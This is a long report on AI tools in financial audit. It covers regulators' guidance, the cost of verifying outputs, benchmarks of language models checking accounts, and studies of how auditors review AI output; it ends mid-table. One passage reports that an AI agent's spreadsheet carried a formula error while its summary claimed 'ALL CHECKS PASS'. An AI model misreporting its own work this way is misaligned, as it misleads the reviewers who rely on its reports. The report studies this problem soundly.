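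The auditor doesn't need to find every misstatement. Suppose the team tests all the large entries separately, so that no remaining unflagged entry exceeds £500. Even if 990 of those entries were entirely fictitious, they would overstate the accounts by at most £495,000. If the materiality limit were £1 million, the 3,000 clean tests would still be useful evidence. Although random sampling often misses rare errors, it is a good way to estimate the most they could add up to, and a tool that scans every entry is not a substitute for that.

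### Coverage and depth

The FRC's warning that whole-population results may be less conclusive about each item matters more for some faults than for others. In the earlier case, a team tests 60 sales contracts and a tool reads all 8,000. We assume that the team detects 95% of written errors in the contracts it tests and the tool detects 60% in those it reads. The team also asks the customer on each of its 60 contracts about unwritten side deals, such as a promise to take the goods back, and we assume that customers who have one admit it half the time. The table gives each method's chance of finding at least one faulty contract.

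| Fault | People test 60 contracts | Tool reads all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Written error in 5 contracts | 3.5% | 99% |
| Written error in 400 contracts | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Unwritten side deal in 400 contracts | 78% | 0% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. The tool's wide coverage makes up for its weaker reading when the fault is visible in the contracts, but doesn't help when the fault is somewhere else. The 99% is optimistic because it assumes the tool's mistakes are independent. If all five contracts used the same confusing template, the tool might miss all of them, and the figure could fall to about 60%.

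An auditor does not know in advance which kind of fault a client has, so no single number can show which method is more persuasive. Some firms and other commenters asked the PCAOB whether auditors would need further evidence if software matched every invoice to a shipment and found no exceptions. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but said the auditor might also need to examine a sample of documents the company received from outside, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. This seems right, because the company's own records can match each other and still be wrong in many ways.

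### When a fallible tool is better than the old procedure

The FRC accepts the argument that a fallible tool can still lower audit risk. The earlier example of this assumed a single overall miss rate, but in practice a tool might work well for most clients and fail completely for one whose ledger has an unexpected format.

Suppose the old procedure misses 20% of misstatements. The new tool misses 5% when it works and everything when it fails. If *f* is the chance of failure, the tool's overall miss rate is:

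0.05 × (1 − *f*) + 1 × *f* = 0.05 + 0.95*f*

The tool would miss fewer misstatements than the old procedure, which misses 20%, as long as the chance of failure, *f*, is below 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. It would miss about 10% of misstatements if *f* were 5%, and about 29% if *f* were 25%.

Testing whether an AI tool's chance of failure is below 16% takes fairly few clients. If the tool worked for 18 randomly chosen clients in a row, the firm could be 95% confident of this. If the tool failed once, the firm would need 29 clients. But the firm also has to recognise failures. If the tool finds nothing, the ledger may be clean or the tool may have missed an error. Running the old procedure alongside won't settle which, because that procedure misses errors too.

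Planting known errors in a copy of the client's data would work better. A working tool would miss three planted errors in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so a total failure would be obvious. The firm could run this check on every audit and return to the old procedure whenever the tool failed it. The overall miss rate would be 0.05 × (1 − *f*) + 0.20 × *f*, where *f* is the share of audits in which the tool fails the check. This is below 20% unless the tool always fails.

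The important figure is the chance of a failure that nobody notices. A tool might catch every planted error and still miss a real fraud designed to look ordinary. Firms have few confirmed frauds to test on, and the next one may look different, so a firm probably cannot know whether the chance of such a failure is 2% or 20%.

The break-even point also depends on how good the old procedure is, which is hard to measure for the same reasons. If the old procedure misses only 10% of misstatements, the tool's chance of failure has to stay below about 5%, and the firm would need 56 clients without a failure to show this. A firm that overestimates how often its staff miss misstatements will adopt the tool too readily.

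Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. Human mistakes are usually spread over many teams and audits, whereas a faulty model update could make a tool fail for every client in the same month. Even if the expected number of missed misstatements were the same, a single fault could undermine hundreds of audit opinions.

The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists cases in which auditors may struggle to obtain enough evidence without technology, such as checking a company's crypto-asset trades against a blockchain. Even a mediocre tool may be a large improvement in these cases, but the auditor still needs sufficient appropriate evidence, and the tool may not provide it.

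### The American amendments

The PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that report on a calendar year, they first apply to the 2026 audit, which auditors will normally finish in early 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the amendments have improved audits.

The PCAOB adopted the amendments partly because it had found auditors who did not properly evaluate the reliability of company data or the items that their analysis had identified. In *Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said some auditors might avoid technology because they were unsure whether the standards allowed it, even when it would be a more effective way to get evidence.

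The PCAOB says the amendments do not address specific matters relating to artificial intelligence. They cover the analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools, which seems broad enough to include a language model that matches invoices. If so, an auditor using such a model would also have to investigate flagged items and consider the unselected ones. The amendments set no limit on how often a model may output made-up figures.

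### The international proposals

On 5 August 2026, the IAASB published proposed revisions to ISA 330 on the auditor's responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, which evaluate figures by comparing them with what the auditor would expect. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) explains that the board chose principles over technology-specific rules because technology changes quickly. Comments are due by 15 December 2026.

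The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standard-setter, summarises the main changes. Under the proposed ISA 500, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not merely consider them. Reliability would have five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter for each procedure. They would obtain evidence of reliability by testing the controls over the information or performing other procedures.

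Under the proposal, information also becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, so saving an AI summary in the audit file would not be enough to create evidence. A new appendix gives guidance on "technological tools", the term that would replace "automated tools and techniques".

The proposed ISA 520 matters most for tools that predict figures. An auditor who relies on a prediction to detect misstatements would need it to be precise enough for that purpose, and would have to investigate if the recorded figure differed from the prediction by more than a set threshold. That threshold could not exceed performance materiality, which auditors set below overall materiality to allow for errors they don't find. If performance materiality were £750,000 and a tool's revenue predictions were often wrong by £2 million, the tool would be too imprecise for this kind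 of test, though it could still contribute to the evidence alongside other tests.

The change to ISA 330 is less obviously about technology but could matter more. Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures, which are designed to detect misstatements, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk. The AUASB reports that the IAASB would replace this requirement with stronger risk assessment and a later evaluation of whether the evidence responds to the assessed risks. The existing rule provides some protection when the risk assessment is wrong. If teams increasingly base that assessment on AI summaries, removing the rule would make an omission in a summary more dangerous. The IAASB would also let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in some cases, though not for significant risks.

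Another change would leave room for new kinds of AI procedure. ISA 330 now defines substantive procedures as consisting of tests of details and analytical procedures, while the new definition would include both but not be limited to them. None of the changes would set an acceptable error rate or establish that scanning a whole ledger and finding no problems provides enough evidence.

The IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to financial periods beginning at least about 18 months after approval, so the first calendar year audited under them would probably be 2030. Auditors will have used several more generations of AI by then. That is a good argument for broad principles, but it also means firms must work out most of the details themselves.

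### Forged and AI-made documents

Suppose a director invents a £400,000 sale and uses AI to produce a purchase order, an invoice and a delivery note. An audit tool compares the documents with the ledger and finds that the customer, date and amount all agree, because the director made them agree. A better model would reach the same result, since every document available to it came from the same person.

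Suppose, using invented figures, that one sale in 1,000 is forged. Genuine sales pass the matching test 98% of the time, and forged ones, which are carefully made, pass 99% of the time. After a match, the chance that the sale is forged is still about one in 1,000, so the match proves very little. A reply that the customer sends directly to the auditor is much more informative. If 95% of genuine sales produce a confirmation but only 10% of forged ones do, a confirmation reduces the chance of forgery to about one in 9,500.

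At an Australian roundtable in April 2026, one participant questioned whether auditors should still accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, saying that falsification is now easier and more sophisticated. The summary of the roundtable by APESB (2026), Australia's accounting ethics board, includes no figures on how often auditors encounter AI-made forgeries.

The IAASB (2025) removed language from its fraud standard that could undermine professional scepticism. Its 2026 proposals would also delete the phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine from ISA 200, the standard on an audit's overall objectives. But the AUASB notes that auditors would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. Checking them all would be very expensive, so auditors would still need some basis for deciding which ones to question, and a convincing forgery would give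 them little reason for suspicion.

The PCAOB has a narrower rule for electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent improper changes. The PCAOB said in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) that it would not penalise auditors for skipping that testing in some cases. Auditors must first consider the risks and the importance of the information, and conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of changes that would make it unreliable.

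That exception saves unnecessary work on low-risk documents, but it depends on the auditor correctly judging how likely tampering is. AI has made convincing alterations easier, so a judgement that was reasonable five years ago may no longer be. The testing can also miss documents that were false from the start. If a real supplier colludes with the director and sends a false invoice, the company can pass it on unchanged, and the auditor will correctly find that nobody altered it.

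Auditors can obtain information directly from banks, customers and suppliers instead of relying on the client. They should still check the contact details independently, because a dishonest director could supply an accomplice's email address. The IAASB is revising its standard on these external confirmations and aims to finish in early 2028.

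## Verification: which outputs can be checked, and at what cost

Suppose a certified tool gives the end date of a client's lease as 2031. Verification means establishing that this answer is right, for instance by checking the lease. Certification shows only that the tool is usually right about leases of this kind. If the tool gets one date in a hundred wrong, the auditor cannot tell from its certification whether 2031 is one of the errors.

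An explanation doesn't verify an answer. The FRC suggests building tools that give the reasoning behind an output and the information considered, mainly so that auditors don't misread the output. This helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the same model writes both the answer and the reasons, and both can be wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, includes a workbook made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The debt schedule contained a formula error, but the workbook's summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS", so an auditor who trusted the summary would have had no reason to open the schedule.

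How an auditor can verify an output, and what it costs, depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Example | How to check it | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated figure | Total operating expenses | Recompute it from the source figures | Number of inputs |
| Statement about a document | The end date of a lease | Read the passage it came from | Number of statements |
| Summary or search | Important matters in the board minutes | Look through the source for anything missing | Length of the source |
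| Estimate | Debts that customers will never pay | Test the data and method, then form a separate view | Difficulty of the judgement |

Many outputs contain several kinds of claim, each of which needs its own check. A memo on a client's leases, for example, might contain totals, dates, an estimate of a fair interest rate and a claim that no other leases exist.

### Recomputing a figure

Figures are the easiest outputs to verify, especially when the source data is machine-readable. American public companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label, period and unit to each number. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims written by language models, looks up each input in the filing, applies the formula and compares the result with the claim.

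One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, with that total blanked out. Research and development cost $34,550 million, and selling, general and administrative expenses were $27,601 million, so the total is $62,151 million. Subtracting operating income from gross profit gives the same figure. A program can do both calculations almost instantly and check the model's answer against them, regardless of how the model reached it.

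Recomputing a figure doesn't show that the inputs were the right ones. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from AI agents working on financial questions. Only two of the errors (1%) were mistakes in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. Missing, wrong or unsupported source data caused 145 (76%), and wrong definitions or methods caused another 32 (17%). A language model sorted the errors and no person validated its labels, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between source data errors and arithmetic errors is very large.

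In one case, an agent took Walmart's figures from the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the calculation on the same figures would give 8.9% again. *NumTrace* (Guan et al., 2026), a benchmark for financial agents, shows a similar pattern. Most of the faulty claims in the benchmark had the right value but attached it to the wrong company, account, period, unit or scope.

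Guan and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests the source, period, unit and definition as well as the arithmetic. It can accept an answer, reject it or abstain for lack of evidence. When the checker could compare answers with the companies' XBRL filings, 99.8% of those it accepted were right. On the harder set of questions that produced the 190 errors, 76.7% of accepted answers were right. An audit firm would have to find out which of these situations its work resembles before letting such a checker replace a person.

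### Tracing a statement to its source

Citations make statements about documents much easier to check. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the tool splits the minutes into sections with fixed identifiers, then prompts the model to cite the section behind each part of the summary. The FRC expects the model to fabricate less when it must give a source.

If the summary mentions a £3 million legal claim and cites section 14, the auditor can open section 14. If the claim is not there, the auditor has caught a hallucination. Distortions can take longer to find, because section 14 may describe the claim accurately while section 19 records that the claimant withdrew it.

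Citations don't expose omissions, because a matter missing from the summary has no citation to follow. Suppose the meeting minutes run to 300 pages and the summary makes 40 statements, each with a citation that takes two minutes to check. An auditor can check all 40 in 80 minutes, and all 40 may be correct even though the summary omits a loan guarantee on page 212. To find omissions like this, someone has to read all 300 pages, which takes ten hours at two minutes a page, however short the summary is.

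### Searching for what is missing

Some omissions are easy to find because the auditor knows how many items there should be. If 8,000 contracts go into a tool and 7,994 scores come out, a count shows that six are missing. Gaps in a run of invoice numbers also reveal omissions. Counting does not work for board minutes, because nobody knows how many important matters they contain without reading them.

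*AbsenceBench* (2025) also tested whether language models could identify text removed from a document, and they did poorly. Their results improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap, but an auditor would have to find the omissions before adding placeholders.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI reviewers of medical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw and measured how often a reviewer scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight reviewer designs, reviewers did so 79–94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but 50–63% of the time when it was an omission.

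Listing the facts in the consultation first and then checking the note for each one helped. The more sensitive of two methods of this kind still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The task with board minutes is similar enough that a firm should test for the same problem.

An auditor can use a version of this method by asking whether the minutes mention any lawsuits, guarantees, new loans or dealings with directors. People, and probably models, can answer these questions more easily than "is anything missing?" But the list contains only matters that somebody thought of in advance, and auditors read minutes partly to learn about things they did not expect.

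### Estimates with no known answer

Suppose a tool estimates that a client will never collect 3% of the £50 million its customers owe, a loss of £1.5 million. The auditor can recompute the £1.5 million, trace the overdue invoices and check that the method matches last year's. But nobody can yet verify the 3%, because it depends on how much the customers eventually pay. Another competent person might estimate 2% or 4%, a loss of £1 million or £2 million. If £400,000 is material to this client, either estimate differs from the tool's by a material amount.

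The auditor can compare last year's estimate with what customers eventually paid. This is a useful test of the method, but it comes a year late, and a method that worked well last year could fail in a recession this year. The FRC says a reviewer may form an independent view and compare the tool's output with it. For an estimate, forming that view is most of the work, so the tool saves little work if the reviewer checks its output seriously.

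*AuditFraudBench* (2026) tests models on real fraud cases, using company filings, corrected accounts and regulators' enforcement records. The models struggled to combine the figures with management's explanation of them and the evidence from later corrections. Researchers can mark the answers only because the fraud has already been discovered. An auditor working on this year's accounts has no later corrections or enforcement records to check a model's answer against.

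### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC's two worked examples show how differently a firm may handle outputs that are expensive to verify.

The minutes tool summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and then combines the results into one summary. Its prompts instruct the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must also look more closely at the cited sections when the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their assessment of risk.

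The firm judged that this reading was a more efficient way to get enough confidence than building a more complex tool. It expects the tool to make the review better focused, and perhaps to provide an insight that the auditor would have missed.

The summary can save time only if the auditor reads some of the meeting minutes faster. An auditor might skim the parts that the summary leaves out or barely covers, but any omitted matter would be in those parts, so the check becomes weaker as the auditor skims more.

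For contracts, the firm gives up on checking each output. Reading 8,000 contracts to confirm their risk scores would defeat the purpose of the tool. The auditor only considers whether the results as a whole fit their understanding of the company, answers any questions that the tool refers to them, and tests the contracts it selects. The firm's confidence in the selection comes mostly from earlier work:

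- Specialists choose the risk signals and their weights, drawing on experience of which signals tend to accompany errors.
- The certification team tests extraction, evaluation and scoring on varied contracts, including ambiguous ones that the tool should refer to a person.
- The firm compares the tool with other ways of selecting risky items before setting the score threshold.

The FRC reasons that a tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance on real audits, because no one corrects its individual classifications in either setting. As with any certified tool, test performance is a less reliable proxy when the client is unfamiliar.

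The FRC also wants auditors who are testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the tool has sorted contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected. This could reveal some faults, such as a clause that the tool misreads every time, but it is a poor way to find risky contracts that the tool failed to select. Testing a small random sample of the unselected contracts could miss a rare problem but would probably expose a complete failure of the tool.

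### The cost condition

An AI tool saves effort only if running it and checking its output cost less than doing the work without it. The cost of certification also counts, spread over the audits that use the tool:

*C* ÷ *N* + *R* + *V* < *M*

Here *C* is the cost of certifying the tool, *N* is the number of audits that use it before the firm has to certify it again, *R* is the cost of running it on one audit, *V* is the cost of checking and correcting its output, and *M* is the cost of doing the same work by hand.

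The minutes tool probably fails this test because it is unlikely to save time. Suppose an audit team needs ten hours to read the minutes, half an hour to run the tool and an hour to go through the summary. If the team still reads everything properly, the work takes 11.5 hours instead of 10, not counting certification. The firm may still think the better risk assessment is worth the extra time.

The contract tool can pass because most of its checking happens in advance. Suppose certification takes 3,000 hours and 150 audits use the tool, which comes to 20 hours per audit. If running the tool and reviewing its results takes another 10 hours, and selecting an equally good sample by hand would take 50, the tool saves 20 hours per audit. With only 50 audits, certification would come to 60 hours per audit, and the firm would lose 20 hours on each. Large firms therefore have an advantage with this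 kind of tool, and frequent model updates reduce that advantage by lowering *N*, the number of audits that share a certification.

A firm can always reduce the cost of verification by checking less, but cost alone doesn't excuse weak evidence. The cost of verification therefore has to include all the checking the output's use requires. If that makes the tool too expensive, the firm can do the work by hand or use the output for something that requires less checking, such as suggesting where to look first.

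False alarms also add to *V*, because someone has to investigate them. This matters a great deal when the tool is meant to find errors.

### How well models check accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the numbers in a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement were consistent. The filings of 43 large American companies provided one clean set of statements each. Panda made the faulty sets by changing one figure in each, usually by between 0.5% and 20%, and had 62 after excluding three in which the changed figure was not visible to the models.

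Fourteen models completed the test. A fifteenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not finish because many of its calls failed. The table also includes a simple program that checks 15 fixed relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

| Checker | Faulty sets flagged | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
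| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95–100% of the clean sets. Seven of these detected every error only because they flagged every set. An auditor would learn nothing from their flags and would still have to check all the sets.

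The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. Panda reviewed the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 identified real differences between figures, but those differences were not errors. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of other current assets, which the simplified statements did not list separately.

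The prompt caused much of this failure. Its checklist included a test of whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which they don't for any company with other current assets. Panda wrote a second prompt warning that some lines might be missing and released it for future tests, but reported no results from it. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two other prompts, though that is only one model. The experiment therefore shows how much a bad prompt can hurt results, but not how well these models would do with a good one. A firm that puts a bad prompt in its approved library will repeat the mistake on every audit that uses it.

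Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates how well it finds realistic errors. Changing a figure by a percentage often left decimals, so $532 million might become $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, as real accounts would, the model caught 79% of the errors, down from 100%. It still raised no false alarms, but with only 43 clean sets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

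That would be a useful screening tool. If 5% of the accounts it checked contained such an error, only about 1% of those it passed would contain one. But Panda altered one figure at a time, at random, whereas a dishonest manager would adjust several figures to keep the statements consistent. A pass would therefore provide very little evidence that the accounts were free of that kind of fraud.

The fixed rules caught even tiny errors in the relationships they covered but missed large errors elsewhere. When Panda expanded the program to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set. Some of the new rules were false for many companies, such as one that treated capital expenditure as the only cash flow from investing. The program and the models therefore failed for much the same reason: they treated a partial list of items as complete.

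A high detection rate can mislead when a tool is biased towards finding fault. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025), a study with PwC Germany, tested whether GPT-4, Llama-2 and other early models could tell if reports met disclosure requirements. With its best prompt on the international standards, the largest Llama-2 model caught 96% of the unmet requirements, and 80% of its objections were right. But about four-fifths of the requirements in that sample were unmet, so a program that always objected would have done at least as well. The researchers were not confident in off-the-shelf models for this work.

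### What the checker has to compare with

Even older models did better when they had complete records. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark, often called AuditBench, and used it to test GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Given each financial statement and the transactions behind it, both models recognised every faulty statement and flagged no correct ones.

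These models are older than almost all those in Panda's test, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 generated the transactions to add up exactly to each line of the original statement, which gave the models something close to an answer key. A real ledger is much larger and messier, but an auditor who gives a tool the full ledger should still expect fewer false alarms than one who gives it only a summary.

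The same two models completed all the remaining steps in only about 1–4% of cases: identifying the type and location of the error, explaining it, citing the right accounting standard and correcting the statement. When a statement contained a single error, GPT-4 found the wrong entry 74% of the time, but its first choice of accounting standard was right only 26% of the time. Reliable error detection would still be useful if an auditor could do the remaining steps.

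Later in 2025, a harder benchmark, *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 models on 1,102 problems from real filings. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. GPT-4o correctly classified 91.8% of faulty relationships between items. On the numerical task, models had to find a reported figure and calculate what it should have been. The best result was 13.86%, from a small finance model, Fin-o1-14B. The score was low partly because 71% of that model's answers did not follow the required format.

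More recent results on this task are far better, mainly because of ordinary software. For *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 new cases and wrote programs to recompute the figures. The programs alone got 86.7% right. Adding a team of AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 87.7%, while adding agents based on the newer GPT-6.1-sol lowered it to 84.0%. In a smaller test, removing the programs cut the score from 88.7% to 62.0% for the Claude agents and from 83.3% to 23.3% for the GPT agents.

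Even Fin-o1-14B scored 83.9% with the help of the programs. Its rise from 13.86% is not an exact measure of progress because the two sets of cases differ, but it suggests that recomputing the figures with software matters more here than using a newer model. All the cases in *AUDITFLOW* contained known errors, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and Panda's experiment shows how important that rate can be.

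### Would better models remove the limit?

The argument that some outputs are too expensive to verify has four premises:

1. An auditor who relies on an output needs good grounds for believing it.
2. Those grounds must come from checking the output itself or from the tool's record on similar work.
3. For some outputs, a thorough check costs about as much as doing the work.
4. For some of those outputs, the tool's record is not good enough for the auditor to skip the check.

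For some outputs, therefore, the firm can't both save effort and have good grounds for relying on the result. One objection is that better models will soon make so few errors that this won't matter.

The first premise comes from the auditing standards, so better models don't affect it. The second premise also seems right. Other audit procedures can reduce how much depends on the output, as they do for the contract tool, but they don't make the output more likely to be correct.

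Designers can make some outputs easier to check, which weakens the third premise. In the extreme case, software can easily check a formal mathematical proof, however hard it was to find, because the proof contains everything the checker needs. A summary doesn't contain what it left out, but a tool could label every paragraph of the minutes as relevant or irrelevant and give a reason, so that each omission is recorded. An auditor could then test a random sample of the paragraphs marked irrelevant to estimate how often the tool wrongly discards something, though the sample could easily miss a single important paragraph.

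The reply is strongest against the fourth premise. People miss things too, and if a firm could show that its tool overlooked fewer important matters than a careful reader, it would be hard to justify making the auditor read everything. The FRC's example allows for this possibility, because the firm's objection was about how consistent current models are.

The firm would still have to show that the tool does at least as well as careful readers. Suppose those readers miss something important in 5% of sets of minutes. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need about 60 tests without a failure. If preparing each test takes ten hours of reading, that is 600 hours, which a large firm could easily manage. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests and 30,000 hours, and a new version of the model could require the firm to start again. For summaries, then, the limit is mostly the work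 of testing, and it will probably recede as models improve and firms collect results.

A newer model won't necessarily be better at a firm's particular task. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 passed every clean set, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 passed none. A different prompt might have reversed that result, but a firm that had upgraded without repeating its tests would not have known that the newer model did worse.

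The reply is much weaker for estimates. A better model may forecast unpaid debts more accurately, and a firm could measure this over several years. But when the auditor signs the opinion, this year's outcome isn't known yet, and past accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model will forecast if the customer base or the economy has changed. Even with a better model, auditors would still need outside evidence to uncover unwritten side deals and careful forgeries.

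## Human review and oversight: whether auditors catch the errors

Most of the checks described so far need a person to carry them out, and an auditor may misread a lease or trust the tool's summary without opening the lease. Researchers have run several experiments on how auditors respond to analytics and AI, but very little of this work measures how often auditors notice a language model's errors.

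### Review, oversight and control points

The FRC calls someone a human in the loop if they direct, authorise or review an AI system's actions or output while it is in use. Review means checking the final output. Oversight takes place at control points while an agentic tool is still working, and includes inspecting intermediate results, letting the tool continue or choosing its next step.

A firm can tie a control point to a stage of the work, a type of action or an amount of work done. A tool that audits operating expenses might stop for review when it has chosen its sample, whenever it is about to email a supplier, and after every 200 invoices. The FRC suggests basing the choice on where the tool is most likely to go wrong, how much a person could help at that point, and how much harm an unnoticed error could do. A stop after sample selection is probably worth having, because the tool may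 have to repeat all its later testing if the sample is bad. A stop at every invoice would probably make oversight worse, because a reviewer who has approved dozens of harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one properly.

Control points can also be dynamic, as in the FRC's contract example, where the tool stops for human review only when the model's confidence is low. This saves a lot of time, but it only helps with low-confidence errors. If the model misreads a refund clause with high confidence, the tool continues without anyone reviewing the clause.

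Pausing the tool for an auditor's decision can also do harm, because the tool uses that decision as an input and an auditor who misunderstands the task can misdirect a run that was going correctly. The FRC also warns of automation bias at these pauses, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### What a real review takes

Reviewers need enough competence to recognise a bad answer. General audit knowledge may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist, and the FRC adds that knowing the particular client helps. Experts can rely too much on AI just outside their own field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of experienced programmers using an AI agent in an unfamiliar programming language. An auditor who knows leases well might likewise trust a fluent AI-written memo on derivatives too much.

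Reviewers also need the source documents and the time to read them. Without the contracts, a reviewer can only judge whether a memo about them sounds right, which is a weak check because language models are very good at writing plausible text.

It helps reviewers to form their own view before seeing the tool's. The FRC gives the example of an AI-generated list of the risks of material misstatement, which a reviewer can compare with the risks they have identified themselves. The order matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, an effect known as anchoring.

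Finally, reviewers have to be willing to disagree, which depends largely on the firm. An auditor who rejects an output has to explain why, redo the work and perhaps exceed the budget, whereas accepting it adds no work that day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving the output, and that firms should drop targets that reward volume. The first recommendation is hard to follow on an audit, because everyone on the engagement team benefits from finishing on time.

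An auditor's approval does not show that the auditor reviewed the work. For example, an agentic tool might compare 200 expense payments with their invoices overnight, report that 196 match and four do not, and ask whether to continue. One auditor looks at the four exceptions and clicks "continue" after six minutes. Another also opens 25 of the 196 matching invoices, which takes 75 minutes, and finds that one is for a director's family holiday. The tool matched the amount and date correctly but did not check what the company was paying for. Only the second auditor reviewed the work, but if those 25 invoices had all been fine, the tool's log would contain the same approval from both.

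*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which human oversight often became procedural rather than substantive. There are public examples in accounting. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, describes well-known firms whose published material cited sources that AI had invented and human reviewers had not caught. According to AB magazine, from the accountancy body ACCA, a vague review is a more likely explanation than no review. These were publications rather than audits, but an invented source is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer only has to check whether the source exists.

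### Experiments with auditors

*Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether auditors follow up a warning from a test that somebody else designed. The researchers gave 173 audit practitioners a case in which a data analytic, a software-based test of a company's figures, showed that sales were mostly consistent with other financial data and industry trends, but one section of the data did not fit, a possible sign of fraud. One group was told it had developed the analytic, and another that it had inherited it. A third group inherited it with a memo explaining how its developers had built it.

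AlphaGalileo's press release *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who had developed the analytic said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's managers. Only 26% of those who had inherited the analytic did so, or 34% if they also had the memo. The researchers attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that the analytic was their own.

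If the result carries over to auditing, it is bad news, because nearly every auditor who uses a centrally built AI tool has inherited it. The memo takes little effort, but its benefit is uncertain, since the rise from 26% to 34% amounts to roughly five people if the three groups were about the same size. Almost half of the developers did nothing about the warning.

How a firm describes its tools can also affect auditors' judgment. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors evaluated a client's valuation of a business unit. The valuation supported the client's goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable net assets. The researchers planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that implied the valuation was too high. They told each auditor that the engagement partner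 thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who were told the tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that supported the client, while those told the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference. The experiment was small, with about 21 auditors for each combination of partner preference and tool description, but it suggests that firms should be careful how they describe a tool to their own staff.

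Other researchers have found auditors trusting AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested what auditors do when their own firm's AI system disagrees with the client. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 seniors from the Big 4 firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), with an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. Evidence from the audit firm suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million.

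Some auditors received this evidence from the firm's human specialists. Others received it from an AI system called Amadeus, which used the same methods, produced the same report and had the same endorsement from the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. In the more structured version, managers applied market data systematically, while in the less structured version they relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's figure.

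| The bank's method | Average correction, human specialists | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
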